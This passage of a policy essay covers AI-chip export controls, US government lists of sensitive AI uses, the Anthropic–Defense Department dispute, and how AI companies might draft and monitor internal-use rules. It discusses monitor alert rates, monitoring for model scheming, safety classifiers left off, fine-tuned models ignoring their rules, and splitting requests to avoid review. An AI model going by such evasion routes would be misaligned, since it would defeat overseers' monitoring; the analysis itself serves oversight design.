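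Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that the new entry lacked a footnote that BIS had attached to earlier listings of this kind. The footnote extends a listing to goods made abroad with American technology, which matters because most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. BIS replied that other rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely agrees with BIS about the most advanced chips. Since 19 November, exporters have also needed a licence to send those chips to Singapore and four other countries, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. For these chips, the listing mainly makes a licence refusal for Megaspeed more likely, while its effect on weaker chips is less clear.

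BIS listed six other companies the same day, including Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary in Malaysia. If the affiliates rule had been in force and Megaspeed owned at least half of Speedmatrix, BIS wouldn't have needed to name it.

### Prosecutions over diverted chips

Since late 2025 prosecutors have brought several cases over AI chips that went to China through other countries.

- In December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, against a network that it held responsible for exporting at least $160 million of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong.
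- In March 2026, prosecutors charged two Americans and a Chinese national with using a front company in Thailand to buy chips for China, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026).
- Also in March 2026, prosecutors charged three men over $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro. One defendant was a co-founder and board member. The indictment alleges that they sent the servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia.

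If the allegations in these cases hold up, they show that large diversions are possible and that the method is to put a harmless-looking buyer in a third country between the seller and China. The alleged involvement of a board member also matters for any system that relies on companies to police themselves, because the people running the sales can defeat the compliance department from inside.

The cases can't show how much diversion goes on. Investigators find the schemes that leave traces or that somebody reports, and prosecutors favour the ones with defendants they can arrest. It isn't clear in which direction this skews the sample, because careful smugglers may never appear in court, while very large shipments may be easier to notice than small ones. The Super Micro figure is more than 15 times the Gatekeeper figure, so the total for known cases depends mostly on whether investigators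 have found the biggest one.

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The evidence probably does not support a narrower range.

Penalties are an equally poor measure. BIS attributes the rise in its administrative penalties, from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, to stronger enforcement. But $95 million of the 2025 total came from one settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip-design software and hardware to listed Chinese buyers. Without it, the increase would have been about $3 million. The count of 65 criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025 is a poor measure for a different reason, because it includes cases about guns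 bound for Mexico, stolen cars and a heroin ring that used drones.

The Cadence case and a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials in February 2026 both involved sales to buyers on the Entity List. Publishing a buyer's name is therefore not enough to prevent such sales, even by large companies with compliance departments. But it makes a violation much easier to prove than when the case depends on what the seller knew about the end use.

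### When an entry catches defenders

Enforcement records mostly contain cases that were missed at first and discovered later. False alarms are recorded less often, but one export control entry produced so many that the people affected organised against it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, which each member then writes into its own law. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the group added entries on "intrusion software". It defined this as software that can either avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that also extracts data, alters data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

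The drafters controlled the systems for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, along with the "technology" (meaning technical information) for developing it. They left out the software itself so that a person whose infected laptop crossed a border wouldn't break the law.

Security researchers objected that the definition described their own work. To prove that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes an exploit, which is code that gets past a protection and makes the program run instructions it shouldn't, as spyware does. A researcher in Berlin who privately sent a software company in California the details of how to build such an exploit could be exporting controlled technology. Publishing the same details to the whole world required no licence, because information in the public domain was exempt, so the entry put a greater burden on private disclosure, the safer choice.

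When BIS proposed its version in May 2015, it received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the proposal for rewriting. That autumn, the legal complications led Hewlett-Packard to drop its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for showing flaws that manufacturers then fix.

In December 2017 the members agreed to stop applying the control on technology to vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, and to exempt software that only delivers updates its user has authorised. The United States put its version into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

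The amendments kept the technical description and exempted certain purposes. This was probably the only workable fix, because an attacker's exploit and a defender's can be the same code. But a spyware company can claim to be doing research. The US government acted more directly in November 2021, when BIS put the Israeli spyware company NSO Group on the Entity List. Listing a company by name avoids restricting researchers by mistake, but NSO had already been selling its phone-hacking tool for about a decade.

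### Delay and cost

Supporters of export controls often concede that determined buyers get around them but argue that the controls are still useful. An evader has to set up companies, pay middlemen and do without the manufacturer's support. Suppose, with invented figures, that intermediaries add 20% to the price of a chip and that officials seize one shipment in ten after the buyer has paid. Each chip that arrives then costs a third more than the list price (1.2 divided by 0.9), and a fixed budget buys a quarter fewer chips. The chips also arrive later, which matters when AI developers compete on how much computing power they have this year.

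Sceptics reply that none of the available evidence measures this. End-use checks, indictments and fines show evasion or enforcement, and nobody has a good record of what the buyer would have achieved without the controls. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants stricter controls, says there is clear evidence that companies tied to China's military industry obtained far more computing power than they could have bought at home. If so, the controls failed to keep American chips from those companies, but the companies might have bought even more without the controls.

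American policy has also changed too often for a clean comparison. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that in January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell some advanced chips to China and began deciding case by case. An increase in China's computing power after that date could come from smuggling or legal sales.

The costs to sellers are easier to measure. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including ones the government hadn't targeted. Their share prices fell relative to the market, a loss of about $130 billion in value, and their bank lending, profits and employment dropped. The untargeted customers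 look like false alarms, although some may have been affiliates that the suppliers were right to avoid. The study doesn't measure whether the listed companies went without the goods.

The argument that controls help by delaying buyers seems most convincing for goods that lose value quickly. A chip that arrives two years late is two generations behind, and its buyer has to keep smuggling newer ones to stay current. But a pump works as well in its fifth year as in its first, so a weapons programme that obtains four through a trader in Dubai has met its need for a long time.

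## Lists of sensitive AI uses that governments and developers have written

Export rules on AI chips limit who can train a powerful model. The US government has also written lists of what its own agencies may do with AI. These lists resemble a developer's internal rules more than chip controls do, because they govern an organization's own staff. Developers have also written limits on AI use, mostly for their customers.

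### The 2024 framework for national security

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, together with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework covered AI in national security systems, roughly the computer systems that serve intelligence, military command and weapons. It barred agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to":

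- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legal rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, sex, religion or similar traits;
- infer a person's emotional state, unless there is a lawful and justified reason;
- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone;
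- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained oversight;
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The phrase "intent or purpose" makes the first few entries hard to audit. One analyst might use AI to identify the organizers of a march because he dislikes their politics, while another does it to predict which roads the march will block. Both could type the same request and get the same names, but only the first would break the rule, and the log wouldn't show their reasons. The word "solely" narrows the first entry further, because a use with any additional reason falls outside it. The FBI's ban on assessments that rest solely on political speech has the same weakness.

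Two entries forbid only what is already unlawful, so they add a reminder rather than a new limit.

Agencies could go ahead with high-impact uses if they added safeguards. The framework defined a high-impact use as one where AI output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks, for example to national security, civil liberties or "democratic values". Agencies had to presume that seven listed activities were high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. These included labelling someone a suspected terrorist or insider threat, and deploying malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight. The framework didn't define "democratic values", the phrase that comes closest to covering an attempt to gain power illegitimately.

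Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to write down the system's purpose, benefits and risks, and test it in realistic conditions. Where practical, someone who hadn't helped develop the system had to evaluate it. Department heads had to add entries that suited their own missions and publish them, with classified annexes where necessary.

The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the framework, but the framework existed to carry out part of NSM-25, so that phrase very likely covers it. The privacy group EPIC objects, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, that the new memorandum has nothing comparable.

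Instead, the memorandum ordered officials to issue a new policy by 3 September 2026 and to keep it as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other agencies. It also bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban does not cover surveillance that is both lawful and authorized.

### The budget office's list

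Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets the rules for other agencies. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and was still in force in autumn 2026, when agencies and auditors were applying it. It prohibits no uses, and its high-impact rules don't bind the intelligence agencies, so it can't fill the gap that the framework left there.

The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume are high-impact. Among them are:

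- safety functions of critical infrastructure;
- medical diagnosis and treatment;
- blocking protected speech or limiting its reach;
- police work such as forecasting crime, monitoring social media and tracking people's location;
- risk assessments of foreigners who want to enter the country;
- decisions about government benefits;
- hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal of federal employees.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* observes that the list omits some uses that the earlier memorandum had included.

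M-25-21's presumption is weaker than it looks because it applies only when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action. Under the 2024 framework, AI that "significantly influences" a listed activity was enough to trigger the presumption. An official who wants to avoid the safeguards can therefore argue that the AI only helped. Having a person make the final decision doesn't by itself exempt a use, because the memorandum states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

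If a tool ranks 500 job applicants and a manager reads only the top 20, the manager chooses whom to hire, but the tool has in effect rejected the other 480. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, applied the principal-basis test in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. It concluded that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The budget office's list still includes pre-employment screening, but OPM's conclusion takes many hiring tools out of its scope.

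M-25-21 handles negative determinations better than any of the older lists. An official who decides that a use in a listed category isn't high-impact must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the finding and its justification, as far as the law allows. Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, so outsiders can look for uses that seem to belong on the list and check whether anyone explained why they don't. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory.

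Agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. The Treasury's tax inspector general later examined five high-impact uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no records of data-quality testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Five cases out of an inventory of 225 are too few to show how often records are missing, and the inspector general didn't check whether other uses should have been on the list.

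### Who can switch a rule off

Each of these documents lets a chief AI officer grant waivers. The Department of Homeland Security went furthest when it revised its AI directive in September 2026.

| | 2024 framework | M-25-21 | Homeland Security directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the officer can waive | Safeguards for high-impact uses | Safeguards for high-impact uses | Any requirement, including bans |
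| Time limit | One year, renewable | The officer must recertify it every year | None |
| Who must hear of it | Agency leaders at once; the department head and national security adviser within three days | OMB within 30 days | No notice to Congress or the public |
| Public record | Yearly count of waivers | Summary of each waiver | None required by the directive |

MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* explains that the department's chief AI officer must consult other officials, document the reasons for a waiver, and stay within the law and government-wide policy. A waiver therefore can't override M-25-21, but M-25-21 doesn't prohibit any uses, so the department can waive its own bans.

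The department kept its ban on improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring" of individuals, but Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* also reports that the department's immigration enforcement agency had just awarded a $125 million contract for services that would help it monitor a million people. The agency said its AI use was subject to the rules. Nobody has shown that the agency needed or requested a waiver.

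### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic and three other AI companies signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Defense Department. A dispute began when the department wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans.

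Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote the company's reasons, which differ for weapons and surveillance. On weapons, Anthropic said that "today's" models weren't reliable enough, so better models could remove the objection. It called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that better models wouldn't remove and, if anything, would make more pressing by making surveillance cheaper.

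Both exclusions are imprecise. A weapon whose operator has two seconds to veto each shot might not count as "fully" autonomous, and "mass" has no numerical threshold.

"Domestic surveillance" is even harder, because the intelligence rules don't use the term as a category. Neither Executive Order 12333 nor the Defense Department's manual has an entry for watching a large part of the population.

Bought data shows why this matters, because it doesn't clearly fit any of the manual's techniques. Suppose analysts asked Claude to search a broker's phone location records for every phone that had been near three particular protests. The department's lawyers could argue that nobody had conducted surveillance, since a broker gathered the records and the department already held them. Anthropic would presumably say that this was the kind of use it had excluded.

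The word "domestic" is also a problem, because the manual lets analysts presume that a person whose location is unknown is a foreigner. If a model sorted through millions of accounts with no known location, an exclusion that used the manual's definitions might not protect any of their owners.

The department's phrase, "all lawful uses", has a different weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) calls lawfulness a minimum standard that will look weaker as AI improves. It notes that capable models could widen surveillance by drawing inferences from many datasets at once, even if the government had obtained every dataset legally. The phrase also leaves the customer's lawyers to decide what is lawful, and its scope changes whenever the rules do. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that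 only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons and that the department could rescind it at any time. NSPM-11 has already ordered the department to update the directive.

If the law had already prohibited every use Anthropic was worried about, the exclusions would not have restricted the department any further. The practical disagreement was therefore about uses that are lawful, or that the department's lawyers could defend as lawful.

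The department also had a serious argument. Officers who plan an operation around a tool need to know that its supplier won't withdraw it partway through, and many people would rather have elected officials than a company decide what the military may do. NSPM-11 adopts this position and directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy.

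By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies, including xAI and Google, in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. That doesn't establish that all eight accepted "all lawful uses" without conditions, since a company could have accepted the phrase alongside limits of its own.

### What the courts decided

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would have the company designated a supply-chain risk. Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March, under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

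In August a federal judge in California ruled that the first designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws. The first statute requires a bad motive, which the California judge didn't find. The appeals court held that the second statute doesn't, so it was enough that Claude might be unreliable during an operation. The dissenting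 judge thought that both laws required malice.

In finding unreliability, the court relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic having told the department that a possible operation would violate Claude's terms of use. Seventeen former national security officials warned in a brief of 20 October that the ruling would discourage AI companies from setting safeguards at all. A developer's internal list faces a similar problem, because an executive who resents a refusal may be able to dismiss the employee who issued it.

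On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its systems and its contractors' work.

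Even if Anthropic wins, it may struggle to find out whether the department respects its exclusions. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid an AI company to retain data from the customer's use. Anthropic would then have no logs to check, and would depend on Claude refusing or on someone inside the department speaking up.

### Rules inside AI companies

Both of Anthropic's exclusions apply to customers and don't limit what the company's own staff may ask Claude to do. A developer can see its own staff's requests, so it could enforce an internal list much more easily than one for customers. Yet no frontier developer appears to have published a list of internal uses that need special approval. Companies may keep such lists privately, but outsiders can't judge or compare them.

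Developers' published safety frameworks, by contrast, mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and require stronger security or restricted access once a model crosses one. These thresholds can limit who uses a model, but they don't distinguish between an engineer who asks it to find a software flaw in order to patch it and a colleague who wants to break into a regulator's email.

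California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act come a little closer because they cover internal use. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. An executive who directs a model to blackmail an official would probably fall outside the definition, partly because the model would be acting under human oversight.

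On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In most companies, internal controls are procedures for checking the firm's own staff, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. They could include a list of sensitive AI uses, and the external auditor could test whether staff followed it. But a company could also adopt controls that cover only security and not the misuse of a model by its leaders.

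Forethought has examined the subject more closely than any of these official texts do, though it hasn't published a list either. For companies, *AI-Enabled Coups* recommended trained refusals and role-based reviews of logs. Forethought's newer essay is about governments, but a footnote adds that AI could also free company leaders from depending on many employees. It calls for a response but doesn't propose one.

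Several of its ideas for government would work inside a company with small changes:

- Log all AI use, and have software send suspicious behaviour to an oversight body. In a company, that body would have to be independent of the chief executive, or the alert could go to the person it concerns.
- Require several people to authorize the most dangerous uses. Forethought suggests this for autonomous weapons, along with a cap on how much force one person can command.
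- Write rules for the model's own behaviour, and test them on many borderline cases so that it doesn't refuse ordinary work.
- Give whistleblowers a protected way to report abuse. For national security staff, Forethought wants this to include Congress.
- Organize AI researchers into a coalition that refuses to work on certain uses. Individual pledges would avoid problems with competition law.

The last idea doesn't require management's agreement, but it does depend on companies still needing those researchers, whose bargaining power may shrink as AI takes over more of their work.

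Forethought is also the only one of these sources to draw on an older precedent. It cites the Church Committee as a case where scandal led to legislation, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, and suggests that something like the court that act created could receive the alerts. The 2024 framework cites none of the three precedents. M-25-21 mentions export controls, but only as something agencies might use AI to enforce. The surveillance court is a useful model for an independent reviewer, but the FBI's experience with search filters suggests a limit, because no one will be alerted to a way of using the model that the company's software doesn't log.

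## Drafting list entries for internal AI use

There is no published list of internal uses, so the quickest way to find out what a company can learn from the older lists is probably to draft an entry and try it on some requests.

Compiling information about identifiable people outside the company is a good test case for drafting an entry. Staff do this every day for good reasons, but it is also what somebody would do first to blackmail a regulator or discredit a reporter. A human investigator might need weeks to read ten years of a person's interviews, court filings and social media posts, while a model can do it in minutes.

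### Three drafts of one entry

The life-sciences lists combined an agent with an effect. An entry built the same way, called the materials draft here, would require review when a request involves listed material and an expert would expect the request to produce a listed outcome. The materials might be home addresses, location records, medical or financial records, and private messages. The outcomes might be unmasking an anonymous person, describing someone's private life, mapping their movements or contacts, and explaining how to put pressure on them.

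The subject draft follows the FBI's approach to sensitive queries. It would require review when a request names or otherwise identifies a public official, a political candidate, a journalist, a political or religious organization, or someone prominent in such an organization. As with the FBI's sensitive queries, the purpose of the request would not matter.

The end-use draft follows export controls. It would require review of a request, regardless of the data or the person involved, if anyone who makes or sees the request knows that someone will use the answer to pressure, discredit, track or punish a person outside the company. As in the export rules, knowing this includes being aware that it is highly probable.

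### Five requests

Suppose staff ask an unreleased model for the following:

1. The security team wants to know who runs an account that sent phishing emails to employees. It gives the model login records and location data.
2. A press officer wants a summary of a reporter's last 30 articles before an interview.
3. An executive wants the model to read a regulator's speeches, interviews and public posts and describe his personal weaknesses. The regulator will rule on the company next month.
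4. The executive wants the same thing but splits it into ten requests, such as a summary of one speech, a list of former employers and a timeline of house purchases. Six of the ten name the regulator, and the others say "this person".
5. A researcher wants to measure the model's surveillance ability. She asks it to find the addresses and daily routines of 50 volunteers who have agreed to the test.

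Only the executive is doing anything harmful. The table shows what happens if an honest colleague sees each request as typed, knows the requester's job, and applies the draft literally.

| Request | Materials draft | Subject draft | End-use draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing account | False alarm | Left alone | Left alone |
| Reporter's articles | Left alone | False alarm | Left alone |
| Regulator's weaknesses, one request | Missed | Caught | Caught |
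| Regulator's weaknesses, ten requests | Missed | Six of ten caught | Missed |
| Surveillance test | False alarm | Left alone | Left alone |
| Missed cases | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| False alarms | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The materials draft gets four of the five wrong. It misses the executive because, although the outcome is on the list, speeches and public posts aren't listed materials. The 2012 policy missed horsepox for much the same reason. The drafter could add public text to the materials, but then nearly every request would meet that condition, and it would exclude almost nothing.

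The subject draft does better because anyone can see a regulator's name in the request. It handles the split task less reliably than the table suggests. A reviewer who receives six separate forms, each about a speech or a job history, might well approve all six. If the executive types "this person" instead of the name every time, the draft catches none of the requests.

The end-use draft catches a single request for a regulator's personal weaknesses just before a ruling, because such a request is an obvious warning sign. Once the executive splits the task, nobody else can see its purpose. An exporter is often unsure of a stranger's plans, but the executive knows his own plan and has the most reason to keep quiet about it. He has still broken the rule, which would help the company discipline him if his purpose later became known.

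These scores depend heavily on the target. If the executive targets a former employee who has filed a complaint, the subject draft misses both versions, because she holds no office and leads no organization. The materials draft would apply if he used her medical records. The regulator's daughter would have no more protection than the former employee.

Five requests are too few to choose between drafts. For ambiguous rules, Forethought recommends a very large effort to find edge cases, including absurd and controversial ones, and test the rules against them. A company could have a model invent thousands of requests and test each draft on them before adopting one. When the 2012 life-sciences policy was written, there was no comparable way to test its wording.

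### A million requests a day

The executive won't submit his own request for review, so the company would need software to look for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff and their AI agents send a million requests a day to internal models, and that ten of them are sensitive. The software flags 90% of the sensitive requests and 0.1% of the others.

- Sensitive requests flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9.
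- Harmless requests flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000.
- Total flagged: about 1,009.
- Review time at ten minutes each: about 10,090 minutes, or 168 hours a day.

The company would need 21 people reviewing for eight hours every day, or about 30 if they have weekends off. They would find one sensitive request in every 112 they read.

Better detection would hardly change this, since catching all ten sensitive requests would add only one case a day. Halving the false alarms would save reviewers 83 hours a day. For half of the flagged requests to be sensitive, the software could wrongly flag only about nine requests in a million. The assumption of ten sensitive requests a day may also be far too high. If there were one a month, reviewers would read about 30,000 false alarms for each sensitive request.

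Some companies already handle volumes like this. According to the newsletter Savvy Monk's summary of an Anthropic report, an AI supervisor that checks code edits and commands inside the company produces roughly 10,000 positives a week. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 238 hours a day. It's unclear from the newsletter whether people read them all.

OpenAI's figures are much lower. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff testing the monitoring system, and none triggered the highest level. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 sessions, so the invented 0.1% may be too high.

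The comparison is limited, though, because OpenAI's top level is designed to catch serious misbehaviour by the model, such as scheming. A model that obediently builds a dossier on a regulator isn't misbehaving in that sense. Davidson drew a similar distinction on the AXRP podcast, saying that people who worry about coups care less about rogue copies of a model than about what people do with the "legitimate" ones.

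OpenAI also says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging but doesn't measure how many cases the monitor missed, because employees report only what they notice.

A second automated check could reduce the reviewers' work. Suppose it looks at the requester's job and all their other requests about the same individual, and dismisses 95% of the false alarms along with one of the nine sensitive requests. Reviewers would then receive 58 requests a day and finish them in under ten hours. The company would catch eight of the ten sensitive requests instead of nine, which most companies would probably accept.

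### Where the analogy breaks down

An AI company can record every request and every answer, which a university can't do for everything that happens at a laboratory bench. Reviewers therefore don't have to rely on a form the requester filled in, and they can return to a request months later. Unlike a virology funder, the company can also apply a revised entry to last year's log and see what it would have caught.

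But a log covers only the systems that someone has connected to it. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the classifiers' logging, so the company got no classifier alerts. The FBI's search filters created a similar blind spot.

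Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of agents that run on its frontier models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls are not designed to stop an executive who deliberately seeks an unmonitored model, and technical employees can often make one. Forethought points out that technical staff frequently fine-tune models (give them further training) during research, and that any fine-tuning process could produce a model that ignores its original rules.

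Access to the log also belongs on the list of sensitive uses. An executive who could search the log might learn which employees had asked the model about whistleblower law.

The second difference concerns materials. The 2012 life-sciences list could name 15 agents because dangerous biology depends on particular organisms, and a register showed who held them. The same AI model can write a press summary or a blackmail dossier, so a company has no comparable materials to list. The nearest substitutes are access to a model without safety filters and the use of very large amounts of computing power, which a company can count. Forethought suggests that projects needing a lot of computing should require more signatures, because they could produce powerful models with secret loyalties. Davidson thinks monitoring such projects would help against both coups and misaligned AI. It wouldn't help in the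 case of the regulator, because compiling a dossier on one person takes very little computing.

AI also works faster than any of the older approval systems. An exporter can hold a pump in a warehouse while officials decide, but a model answers in seconds, and the company can't take the answer back once an executive has read it. Checking afterwards is easier and interrupts less work, so a company would have to reserve advance approval for the few requests where the answer itself does the damage.

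The most serious difference from the older systems is that, inside an AI company, the person the list exists to restrain may also appoint the reviewers. In the older systems, a reviewer is usually trying to restrain a scientist, an agent or a salesman.

### Who approves, who waives and who audits

| | Life sciences, 2026 policy | FBI sensitive investigative matters | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
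| Who classifies first | The investigator, and the institution vouches for the answer | The agent | The exporter |
| Who approves | The funding agency, after a recommendation from a central review body | FBI executives, after review by an FBI lawyer | BIS |
| Who may waive | Nobody, but agency heads may request a faster review | Nobody, but a field office acting on a tip may get approval up to five business days late | BIS, which can write exceptions or suspend a rule |
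| Who audits | The central review body and White House offices | The Justice Department, by sampling, and the FBI's own inspectors | BIS checks buyers, and the Commerce Department's inspector general checks BIS |

In the life sciences and in export control, the approver works for a different organization from the requester, so a professor can't fire the funding agency official and a pump company can't fire the BIS official. At the FBI, the approver is the requester's superior. Approval by a superior restrains an overeager agent but does little when the idea comes from senior officials, which is why Congress barred political appointees from approving the most sensitive searches.

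The FBI has sometimes included outsiders in reviewing its sensitive activities. When it revised the 2008 edition of its internal guide, it created a Sensitive Operations Review Committee, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes released government records. The joint FBI and Justice Department committee reviewed and monitored sensitive activities that no other oversight committee covered. The FBI had some of the votes, but it couldn't treat these activities as a purely internal matter.

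An AI company is more like the FBI than a laboratory or an exporter, but it has less supervision. Staff classify their own requests, managers approve them, the chief executive can change the rules, and the auditors are usually the company's own employees. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that chief executives of AI companies face few effective checks in practice.

### Features the entry needs

The people who approve a request shouldn't depend on the person who makes it. For requests from most staff, a lawyer in another department would be independent enough. For an executive's requests, the company needs reviewers whom executives can't pay, promote or dismiss. The independent directors could appoint them, for instance. Requiring several signatures also helps, partly because each signer might tell others about the request. Davidson thought that telling staff to keep quiet about a coup would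 backfire on a company.

The reviewers also shouldn't have final authority over what the entry means. Forethought warns against training powerful AI systems to defer completely to a committee that interprets their rules, because the committee could then seize power itself. A company can reduce that risk by assigning approval, revision and audit to different people.

Doubt about who a person is should lead to review, as it does under the FBI's rules on who counts as prominent or as news media, but doubt about purpose alone should not. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20,000 of the million daily requests mention somebody outside the company. If any doubt about purpose also led to review, most of those requests would need a reviewer, and at ten minutes each they could take up to 3,300 hours a day.

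The FBI lets the official who authorizes an assessment decide whether its residual clause applies, but an executive would not use such a power against himself. In a company, any employee or reviewer should be able to refer a request that no entry covers. Forethought also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. A model that could refer a request without refusing it would be useful when the request looks suspicious but its purpose is uncertain.

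A decision that a list entry doesn't apply needs a reason and a second reader. An unrelated FBI rule is a good model. As GAO describes it, agents who learn of a threat to someone's life must normally try to warn the intended victim. A decision not to warn needs a senior official's approval if time permits, and agents must record the reason in every case. A company could likewise require a written reason whenever someone considers an entry and decides that it doesn't apply.

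Auditors should then check a random sample of those written decisions, and the company should set a minimum share for them to check. The 2026 gain-of-function policy lets auditors check none. Auditors shouldn't spend much time sampling the raw log. In the million-request example, about 999,000 requests a day go unflagged, and one of them is sensitive. Auditors who read 1,000 unflagged requests at random every day would find a missed case about once in three years.

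Finally, the entry needs a fixed revision date. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 calls for a review at least every four years, which is too slow for a technology that changes several times a year. A company could revise its list every six months and whenever a substantially more capable model goes into internal use. Delaney and colleagues want developers to write a new risk report when such a model goes into internal use, and they suggest sending the indicators of insider threat confidentially to regulators. Companies could send refusals, waivers and audit results with them. The old wording should stay in force until new wording replaces it, so that the entry doesn't lapse if a company misses the revision date.

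### A revised entry

With those features, the entry might require staff to get approval before using any internal model to:

1. compile anything beyond published work and official biographies about a public official, a candidate, a journalist, someone prominent in a political or religious organization, a director or auditor of the company, anyone with a complaint or claim against it, or a close relative of any of these people;
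2. unmask an anonymous person, or describe the weaknesses, movements, contacts or private life of anyone outside the company, even from published sources;
3. carry out any part of a task when they know that somebody will probably use the result to pressure, discredit, track or punish a person outside the company.

These conditions would apply:

- If staff can't tell whether a person belongs to a group in clause 1, they treat the person as belonging to it.
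- Everything one member of staff asks about the same individual within 90 days counts as a single request, including what an AI agent asks on that person's behalf.
- The security team may respond to a live attack at once and must file for approval within a day.
- One approval can cover a whole project for up to six months.
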